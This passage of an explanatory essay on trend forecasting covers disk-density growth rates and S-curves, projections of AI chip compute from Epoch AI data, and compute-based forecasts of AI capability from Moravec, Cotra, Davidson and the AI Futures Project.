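The simplest test for a change is a rolling growth rate, which uses only the latest few years and moves forward each year. These are the rates for disk density, from IBM's figures:

| Year | Yearly growth over the past three years | Yearly growth over the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 12% | 19% |
| 2016 | 7% | 8% |
| 2019 | 6% | 8% |
| 2022 | 0% | 2% |
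| 2025 | 18% | 10% |

The three-year rate showed the slowdown sooner and shows the recent rise more strongly, but it is more sensitive to the timing of individual products. In six of the fifteen years to 2023, the best density on sale didn't change, so a rate based on a single year would be nearly useless. Calculating the rate over two window lengths is an easy safeguard. If the two rates differ, the trend may be changing, or one new product may be distorting the shorter-window rate.

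A fit with a break allows one growth rate up to a certain year and another after it, with the year chosen to minimize the squared errors. For the yearly changes in the logarithm of disk density from 2008 to 2025, the best single break comes after 2011. Growth averages 25% a year through 2011 and 8% a year afterward, and the squared errors are 36% smaller than with one constant rate. Breaks after 2009 or 2010 fit almost as well, so the method can't date the slowdown to a particular year.

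Adding a break improves the fit even when the trend hasn't changed, so the improvement needs to be tested. The F statistic divides the reduction in squared errors by the average squared error that remains, adjusted for the two fitted rates. Here it is 8.3. If the forecaster had picked the break year in advance, anything above about 4.5 would be significant at the 5% level. Searching for the best year makes it easier to find a break by chance, which raises the threshold to nearly 9.

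By that standard the slowdown narrowly fails the test, because IBM's data contain only three yearly changes from before the break. Hardly anyone doubts that it happened, though, since earlier sources show much faster growth over several decades. A short series can fail to confirm a real change, so a negative result is weak evidence that the old trend continues.

The same problem is worse for the recent rise. A second break after 2023 also improves the fit, but the new growth rate would depend on only two yearly changes. Until there is more data, a forecaster can project density at both rates. From 2,130 gigabits per square inch in 2025, growth of 6% a year leads to about 2,800 in 2030, and 23% leads to about 6,100. The forecaster can then give each scenario a probability instead of averaging the two rates.

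### Physical limits and S-curves

Physical limits can warn of a slowdown before it appears in the data, as Kryder's range for perpendicular recording did. But a limit usually applies to one design, and engineers may find another. Kryder's slides include an older estimate of the maximum density for disks, already marked "broken". In 2009 PhysOrg reported that flash would reach technical limits before 2020. Manufacturers instead stacked the cells vertically, and flash density rose from 280 gigabits per square inch in 2009 to 4,700 in 2020.

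Some forecasters build the limit into the curve itself. On an S-curve, a technology improves at a roughly constant percentage rate at first, then more and more slowly as it nears a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the year in which y reaches half of L. The case for S-curves is that nothing physical can grow exponentially forever, so a forecast without a ceiling must eventually fail, as the 40% projection for disks did.

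The case against them is that the ceiling is very hard to estimate. While y is far below L, the formula is almost the same as

y = L e^(−r t₀) × e^(rt)

which is ordinary exponential growth. Data from this period determine r and the combined term L e^(−r t₀), but not L itself. A ceiling ten times higher, reached correspondingly later, fits equally well.

Even data from the slowdown may not solve this problem. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in a straight line as y rises and reaches zero at L, so extending that line should give the ceiling. Disk density grew 25% a year from 2008 to 2011, 8% a year from 2011 to 2017 and 2.6% a year from 2017 to 2023. Typical densities in those periods were about 530, 950 and 1,300 gigabits per square inch. If growth rate is plotted against density, a line through the first and last points reaches zero growth at about 1,400 gigabits per square inch.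 Someone using this method in 2023 would have concluded that disks were already at their ceiling, but two years later their density was 50% above that estimate.

Defenders of S-curves can reply that 1,400 was roughly the ceiling for the old recording method, and that heat-assisted recording has started a new curve. A series of S-curves, each beginning as the last one flattens, can look like steady exponential growth over several decades. But the next curve may start late, as it did with heat-assisted recording. A trend can also slow for a long time without flattening, as Koomey's law did after 2000.

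An S-curve is therefore more useful for a single method with a known limit than for a whole technology. A longer forecast requires knowing which method comes next and how close it is to mass production. Kryder and Kim's growth rate led to a density more than 20 times the most that Kryder had expected from perpendicular recording. Reaching it depended on methods that were not yet on sale in 2009: heat-assisted recording and probably also bit-patterned media, which would store each bit on its own magnetic island.

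## Projecting the computing power available for AI

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rose about 40-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. Buyers spent 16 times as much, and each dollar bought 2.5 times as much performance. Since 2024 growth has been slower, about 2.5-fold a year. How long that can last depends mostly on money, factories and electricity, and less on the price-performance trends recorded in hardware data.

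### Spending times price-performance

The basic accounting is one multiplication:

computing power bought = spending × performance per dollar

The growth factors for spending and performance per dollar also multiply. If spending grows 70% in a year and performance per dollar grows 49%, the computing power bought grows by a factor of 1.70 × 1.49, or about 2.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to calculate each factor's share of the growth.

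Epoch AI's quarterly table of chip spending, the source of its 49% estimate, contains both quantities. The figures below are a calculation from that table, in constant dollars:

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold | Share of growth from performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 5.9-fold | 1.03-fold | 6.1-fold | 2% |
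| First quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 2.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 6.6-fold | 48% |
| Whole period | 15.9-fold | 2.5-fold | 40-fold | 25% |

Over the whole period, better price-performance supplied 25% of the growth, since the logarithm of 2.5 is 0.93 and the logarithm of 40 is 3.70. (Fitting lines to all twelve quarters instead of comparing end points raises its share to 31%.) Higher spending accounted for almost all of the surge in 2023, but after that, better chips contributed about as much as bigger budgets.

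The split between spending and performance per dollar also depends on profit margins. If Nvidia halved its prices and sold the same number of chips, spending would halve and performance per dollar would double, but the computing power sold would not change. A forecaster who extends both trends separately should therefore check that they don't rest on conflicting assumptions about prices, such as a spending boom that leaves chips cheap.

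Companies that rent chips need a different price series. Rental prices per GPU-hour rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so renters got less computing per dollar even though chips were still improving.

### How much computing power there is

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Most of the underlying estimates have 90% ranges that span a factor of roughly 1.5 in either direction.

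As a rough check, converting all twelve quarters in the spending table to H100 equivalents at the 2025 price of about $26,000 each gives about 22 million. Nearly all of the gap between this total and the one from the sales data comes from one chip, Nvidia's GB300, which counts as about 3.8 H100s in the spending table but only 2.5 in the sales data. The higher figure reflects the GB300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, while the lower one is based only on 8-bit speed.

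As with disks, the growth rate depends on the starting date. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that quarterly sales of computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated growth of 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling about every nine months. Growth in 2023 had been roughly sixfold. Over three years, the older rate gives a 36-fold rise and the newer one a 16-fold rise. The newer rate is the better basis for a forecast because the older one includes a surge that has ended.

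There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold. Much of the difference is probably due to memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model runs. The total memory bandwidth of AI chips has been growing 4.1-fold a year by Epoch AI's count. A forecast of how many agents the world could run would therefore be too low if it used only operations per second.

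### Why the stock and the largest training runs grow at other rates

The installed stock of computing power is the sum of past sales. If sales always grew at a constant rate, the stock would grow at the same rate, but after a surge in sales, the stock's growth takes a while to slow down. Suppose sales are 1 unit in the first year and 6 in the second, then grow 2.5-fold a year to 15 and 37.5. The stock goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5. Its growth falls from sevenfold to 3.1-fold and then 2.7-fold, still above the 2.5-fold growth of sales. Something similar happened in 2025, when the stock tripled while new computing power grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI.

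Chips also take time to install. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If it is two quarters, about 12 million were. The delay hardly affects long-run growth, but it matters for estimating how much computing power was running on a particular date. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes little difference while most of the stock is new.

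A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world total if the company takes a larger share of it. OpenAI disclosed that its data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 gigawatts a year later and 1.9 gigawatts a year after that. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly fourfold growth a year. Power only tripled each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was still using only 10% to 15% of the computing power in operation worldwide.

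Training runs have grown faster still. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 4.1-fold growth a year since 2010 across a wider set of models, mostly because developers used larger machines. The computing power of the most powerful single data centre has recently doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The rest of the growth in training compute has to come from longer runs, using several sites at once, running chips closer to their peak speed, or switching to shorter number formats.

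All these rates must eventually converge, because no company can use more chips than exist. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year to sustain fourfold annual growth in computing power. Epoch AI considers $1 trillion of worldwide AI investment plausible in 2027. From there, spending would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically. So a forecaster who extends the fivefold annual growth in training compute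 to 2030 should say where the chips would come from.

### The AI 2027 forecast, and what happened

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), is a conventional forecast that doesn't depend much on the scenario. It projected that the world's AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

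Dean's accounting uses silicon instead of dollars. Computing power produced equals the area of chips made, times the performance of each square millimetre. This split separates better technology from more manufacturing, and prices don't enter into it. The two inputs came from different kinds of evidence:

- Chip efficiency would grow 1.35-fold a year. This was an extrapolation of Epoch AI's historical trend, which Dean checked against the announced and rumoured specifications of Nvidia's next chips.
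- Chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year. This came from factory plans for the two scarcest steps, advanced packaging (joining processors to their memory) and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix projected a 1.6-fold rise in demand. Dean expected both to beat their plans and double each year, but then took off a factor of 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make.

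Dean ruled out a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are printed, before 2028. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, so their production could grow for years by displacing other products. Dean expected wafers to limit production after 2027, slowing its growth to 1.25-fold a year.

The table compares these figures with later estimates. The estimates for computing power come from Epoch AI's sales data, and the one for power comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a 2026 projection that builds on Dean's.

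| Quantity | Dean | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2024 (million H100-equivalents) | 5 | About 5 |
| Sold in 2025 | 11 | About 14 |
| Total at the end of 2024 | 8.5 | About 7 |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 | About 20 |
| AI data-centre power at the end of 2025 (gigawatts) | 15 | About 30 |

The forecast for the total was only about 10% too low, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from too large a stock and then expected too few new chips.

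The extrapolated input was more accurate than the one based on factory plans. Nvidia's B200, which along with its successor dominated sales in 2025, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and has about twice the silicon. It is therefore roughly 1.25 times as fast per unit of area, close to the 1.22 that Dean assumed for the average chip, so the surplus must have come mainly from making more silicon. By this rough estimate, production about doubled in 2025, and Dean's forecast would have been closer without the deduction for difficulty.

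The power estimate was half what it should have been. Much of the gap comes from Dean's assumption that a data centre needs about 1.4 times the rated power of its chips, whereas Epoch AI puts the ratio at roughly two. An error like this matters little for a forecast of computing power, but it would matter a lot for planning an electricity grid.

If the total computing power available for AI keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, more than the 40 million Dean forecast. Dean was also close on the leading company, forecasting that it would use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025. OpenAI went from 400,000 to 1.7 million over that year.

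The projected training runs look less accurate. Dean expected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to finish by February 2026, but the largest run Epoch AI lists, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶. Companies disclose little about training, so there may be larger runs. Still, the total supply of chips is much easier to forecast than how a company will divide them between training, experiments and customers. Dean called that part of the forecast a best guess.

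### Limits on chips, memory, power and money

In 2024, Epoch AI published the best-known study of these limits, on whether AI training could keep scaling through 2030. Epoch extrapolated past growth in training compute, about fourfold a year, to a run of around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of the decade. It then compared that figure with the likely supply of power, chips and training data, and with the delays in passing data between chips. It drew these limits mostly from industry plans and technical estimates. Epoch concluded that such a run was probably feasible, with power as the tightest limit. Reaching that scale by the end of 2030 would take a 400-fold increase in training compute from Grok 4 in mid-2025, or about threefold growth a year.

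Later work has made some of those limits more specific, most clearly for memory. AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so production can no longer grow much by taking memory from other buyers. It now requires more HBM factories or chip designs that need less HBM. HBM's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%.

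Lithography, the printing of circuits onto wafers, could later become the limit. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only one company makes. Europe 2031 projects that growth in AI computing power will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, largely because of these machines. It projects that total AI computing power, measured in data-centre power, will rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031.

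The near-term growth rates in that projection are extrapolated, and its ceiling is based on the supply of chipmaking machines. About 700 of these machines should exist by 2031, enough to produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI, it would provide 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly above the projection. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of one half, and nobody knows what the actual share will be.

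Gigawatts, though convenient for grid planners, are a misleading measure of computing power. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI capacity measured in gigawatts but only about 5% measured in H100-equivalents, because its chips use more power for the same work. Gigawatts also understate growth, because computing per watt is increasing. OpenAI's figures imply an increase of about a third each year. At that rate, a twelvefold rise in electrical power between 2026 and 2031 would mean about 50 times as much computing power.

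Forecasts of electrical power vary widely. The International Energy Agency expects electricity demand from AI data centres to double by 2030 (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). That forecast is for electricity demand rather than installed capacity, but this difference can't explain the gap between twofold and twelvefold growth. Individual forecasters also revise their projections quickly. In July 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF projected 194 gigawatts for US data centres in 2035 (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*), up from 106 gigawatts seven months earlier and about 78 in April 2025.

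For the next year or so, counting construction sites is more reliable than extrapolating hardware trends. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast in *Datacenters 2027* that about 50 gigawatts of data centres would open worldwide in 2027. An investor had guessed 25 gigawatts, and they replied that 40 campuses alone, all due in 2027 and mostly more than half built, add up to over 24. This is good evidence that 25 is too low, but it doesn't establish that 50 is right. Counting sites also can't be used to forecast 2030, since builders haven't started on most of the sites that would open then.

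Companies also need money to fill finished data centres with chips. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimated that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. At that price, 50 gigawatts would cost about $2 trillion if all of it were for AI. The five largest spenders (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) will invest a little over $800 billion in 2026. Other companies will pay for part of the difference, but some sites may open with fewer chips than they have room for. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also suggest that the shortage could move from data centres to chips.

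The five companies' investment has about doubled since 2025 and, for the first time, exceeds the cash their businesses generate. The companies increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans. Van Nieuwerburgh projects 183 gigawatts of new US capacity by 2032. Building it, together with work on later projects, would cost an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, electrification or telecoms booms took. The projection is based on a pipeline of planned projects, so it assumes that lenders will keep financing them.

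### What different spending paths imply for 2030

The accounting from the start of this section can turn such assumptions into totals. Take 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and suppose that sales in 2026 are 2.5 times the 14 million of the year before. From 2027, let performance per dollar grow 49% a year and vary only the growth of spending:

| Yearly growth in spending after 2026 | Spending in 2030, relative to 2026 | Total sold by the end of 2030 (H100-equivalents) | Increase since 2025 |
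|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.5 billion | 24-fold |
| 30% | 2.9 | 1.0 billion | 50-fold |
| 70% | 8.4 | 2.4 billion | 120-fold |

The last row continues the recent trend, which would have the five large companies investing almost $7 trillion in 2030 if they kept their present share of spending. The middle row is close to Europe 2031's projection when its gigawatts are converted to computing power. Even the first row gives a 24-fold increase, so an end to spending growth would slow the expansion of AI computing power but not stop it.

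Uncertainty about price-performance matters less than uncertainty about spending. Using the ends of Epoch AI's range, 36% and 66% a year, moves the middle row's total to between about 0.8 and 1.4 billion, less than a twofold difference, whereas the three spending paths differ by a factor of five.

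## From computing power to forecasts of AI capability

Cheaper hardware probably accounts for only about an eighth of the recent growth in what AI developers can train, and bigger budgets and better algorithms account for the rest. The first people to forecast AI from hardware trends left out both budgets and algorithms. They estimated the computing power of a human brain and projected when $1,000 would buy that much. Later models added spending and algorithms, and then the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which is now the main reason some forecasts give very early dates. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved its date for automated AI research to 2027, mainly because of an estimate of how fast one company was making progress.

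### A brain for $1,000

Moravec based his 1998 forecast on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It seems to detect about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching a retina would therefore take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. He argued that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once a computer that fast cost about $1,000.

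The last step is to read the date off the trend:

year = starting year + T × log₂(target / starting level)

where T is the doubling time and both levels are in MIPS per $1,000. Moravec thought performance was doubling every 12 months and expected suitable computers in the 2020s.

Grace (2015), who ran AI Impacts, compared Moravec's curve with actual hardware prices. The curve implied about 2.3 million MIPS per $1,000 in 2015. Actual hardware cost about three times as much as that, which is close for an 18-year extrapolation. Going from 2.3 million to 100 million MIPS per $1,000 takes 5.4 doublings. Counting from 2015, hardware would reach that level in 2020 with one doubling a year, in 2023 with one every 18 months, and between 2031 and 2041 at the slower rate AI Impacts found up to 2017, a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years.

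The figure for the brain is much less certain than the trend. Moravec checked it against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as at ordinary tasks, but he had no independent evidence for that fraction. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled that his first estimate, from the 1970s, was about 10¹² operations per second, a hundredth of the later one.

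In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2019, and in a 2001 essay he moved the date to 2023. He predicted human-level AI for 2029.

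Whether Moravec was right depends on the chip used for comparison. At the conversion rate Grace used, 100 million MIPS is about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card released in September 2020, offered about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision for $699, or more than 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000. By that measure, his date was very accurate, ignoring the cost of the rest of the computer. But AMD's Ryzen 9 3950X, a fast desktop processor of the time, ran at about 750,000 MIPS for $749, about a hundredth of the target per dollar.

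In 2025 an H100 delivered about 4 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations per second for each $1,000, one five-hundredth of Kurzweil's threshold. If performance per dollar grew 49% a year, closing that gap would take another 16 years. Gaming cards offer better value but still fall far short. Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI now looks much more accurate than his date for the hardware.

Neither forecast included the cost of training. A brain running at Moravec's rate would do about 10²³ operations in its first 30 years. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 5,000 times as many. Companies pay for this much training because they can run as many copies of the trained model as their chips allow. Moravec partly anticipated this when he wrote that robots could copy one another's learning and imagined large factory computers doing the training. But he priced only the machine that runs the finished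 program, and he doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one human.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made training the centre of her forecast in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For each future year, Cotra asked whether the largest affordable training run would be big enough:

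spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ training compute required

Her main assumptions about how these quantities change were:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling about a millionfold.
- The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. That budget then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of US GDP.
- Better algorithms halve the training compute required every two to three years, up to a limit.

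Cotra used biology to estimate the starting value of the requirement. She assumed the brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure if an instruction counts as one FLOP. Growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, so her lowest anchor, the computation a brain does in that time, was 10²⁴ FLOP. Her highest was 10⁴¹ FLOP, her estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She gave these two anchors weights of only 5% and 10%, and gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which she derived from how much training neural networks need as they get larger. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that the requirement is no larger than the affordable run. It reached 50% in about 2050.

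The three assumptions combine into growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement therefore delays the forecast by about 2.6 years, and the two extreme anchors, 17 factors of ten apart, imply dates at least 44 years apart. Hardware has far less effect on the forecast. If prices halved every 1.5 years instead of every 2.5, each factor of ten would take 2.1 years instead of 2.6. The ceiling on price improvement hardly affects the 2050 date, since prices would take 50 years to fall a millionfold.

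Cotra's assumption that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years was probably too cautious. It implies that performance per dollar grows 32% a year, while Epoch AI estimates 49% for 2023 to 2025. Over five years, performance per dollar would grow fourfold at the first rate and sevenfold at the second. In her model, that difference brings the forecast forward by only about eight months.

Her own revisions were much larger, and none of them required a new estimate of the hardware trend. In 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040. One of the main reasons was that she changed the target, having come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough because it could speed up everything else. In a published discussion in late 2023, her median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, or about 2036.

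### When AI does the research

Cotra's equation treats algorithms as something that improves on a fixed schedule. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, let progress feed back on itself in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model steps forward through time as follows:

1. Multiply training compute by the gains from better algorithms. The result is effective compute, which measures a training run by how much older methods would have needed to match it.
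2. Work out what share of human cognitive tasks AI can do with that much effective compute.
3. Add the automated work to the human work in the economy, in chip design and in AI research.
4. Use the larger research effort to calculate the next improvements in hardware and algorithms, and return to the first step.

Davidson's central estimate was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and AI able to do 20% of them would need a ten-thousandth of that. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would take ten years to cover the gap. In Davidson's model it took about three years because of feedback, as investors spend more when AI becomes useful and AI does more of the research.

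A stripped-down version shows why such models can give very different answers. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, AI does all the research, and each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the efficiency of algorithms r times. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the rate of research, but the next doubling also needs more research than the last. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

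2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and ten doublings take 6.3 times as long as the first. With r = 0.8, each takes 19% longer, and ten doublings take 25 times as long as the first. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take about three years with r = 1.2 and 12 years with r = 0.8. Nobody knows r well enough to choose between these values, and data on hardware trends can't determine which is right.

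Some algorithms greatly improve efficiency only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If much past progress came from such algorithms, it depended on growth in computing power and would slow if that growth stopped. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. He expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress over a few months at a time, when the scale of training has barely changed. This is a guess about the companies' internal practice, and he asks them to publish the data that would test it.

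### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project also uses effective compute. Its model projects computing power and research staff, calculates how quickly algorithms improve, and simulates AI taking over first coding and then the choice of experiments. The hardest part is deciding how much effective compute each milestone requires.

At first the project set this level using task length, measured by how long a task takes human professionals. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. The project could extend this trend until it reached an automated coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

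That approach has a serious weakness, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It is unclear what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles, then extend that trend. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, it will reach 2 after a year, and they will work three times as fast.

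The project's forecasts moved in both directions before November. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They also expected slower growth in training compute and staff to hold progress back, before counting any help from AI. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

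The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a speed-up below 4%.

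They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers without AI:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
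| Extend the speed-up per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

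The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use METR's estimate, reports from AI company staff or Anthropic's own figures. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Crediting 80% of that to AI gives 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold, and the low end is no higher than the speed-up that one version of the forecast assumed for May 2026. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

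An observed result that a model had given less than a 4% chance should reduce confidence in the model, the measurement, or both. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. The full model still uses projections of computing power, but the hardware data do not explain the revision.

### How long a thousandfold gain takes

A forecaster who needs a thousandfold increase can get very different dates depending on what is allowed to grow:

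| What grows | Growth per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, doubling every 2.5 years | 1.32-fold | 25 |
| Performance per dollar at Epoch AI's recent rate | 1.49-fold | 17 |
| Performance per dollar, doubling every 1.5 years | 1.59-fold | 15 |
| Total computing power at its recent rate | 2.5-fold | 7.5 |
| Total computing power, growing faster | 3.8-fold | 5 |
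| Total computing power at its recent rate, with algorithms improving threefold a year | 7.5-fold | 3.4 |
| Total computing power at its recent rate, with algorithms improving sixfold a year | 15-fold | 2.6 |

Whether price-performance doubles every 1.5 or 2.5 years is disputed. The difference changes the wait by ten years if the budget is fixed, but by much less if spending also grows and algorithms improve. In the last row, replacing 49% with Cotra's 32% and leaving spending growth unchanged would lengthen the wait from 2.6 years to 2.7.

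The projections in the last four rows also depend on spending continuing to grow. For computing power to grow 3.8-fold a year for five years, spending would have to rise more than a hundredfold.

### How much of the growth comes from hardware

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by about a factor of two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues used a statistical model to place many tests on one scale, so that they could compare AI models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year. A 2024 study, also led by Ho, found that the compute language models needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

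Combining these with Epoch AI's figures for training compute (fivefold a year) and performance per dollar (49%) gives a rough breakdown. The shares come from logarithms, as in the previous section:

| Source of growth in effective compute | Growth per year | Share if algorithms improve sixfold | Share if they improve threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 12% | 15% |
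| Higher spending, longer runs and other increases in training compute | 3.4-fold | 36% | 45% |
| Algorithms | Sixfold or threefold | 53% | 41% |

The training trend starts in 2020 and the price trend in 2023, but no plausible adjustment for this difference would make price-performance the largest item.

The cost of using AI models shows a similar pattern. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming from April 2024 to late 2025. Their method works like a hedonic price index, with test scores as the measure of quality. For the best-value models, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models anyone can download and run, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall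 in cost was about threefold a year.

If hardware improved 49% a year over the same period, it accounted for roughly a sixth to a quarter of the total fall in cost. The averages cover a wide range of rates. On the science test, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. The total cost of running the tests stayed level or rose because developers kept moving to larger models that write out longer chains of reasoning.

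Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, and many with far less. Outsiders had usually assumed that these models took more compute.

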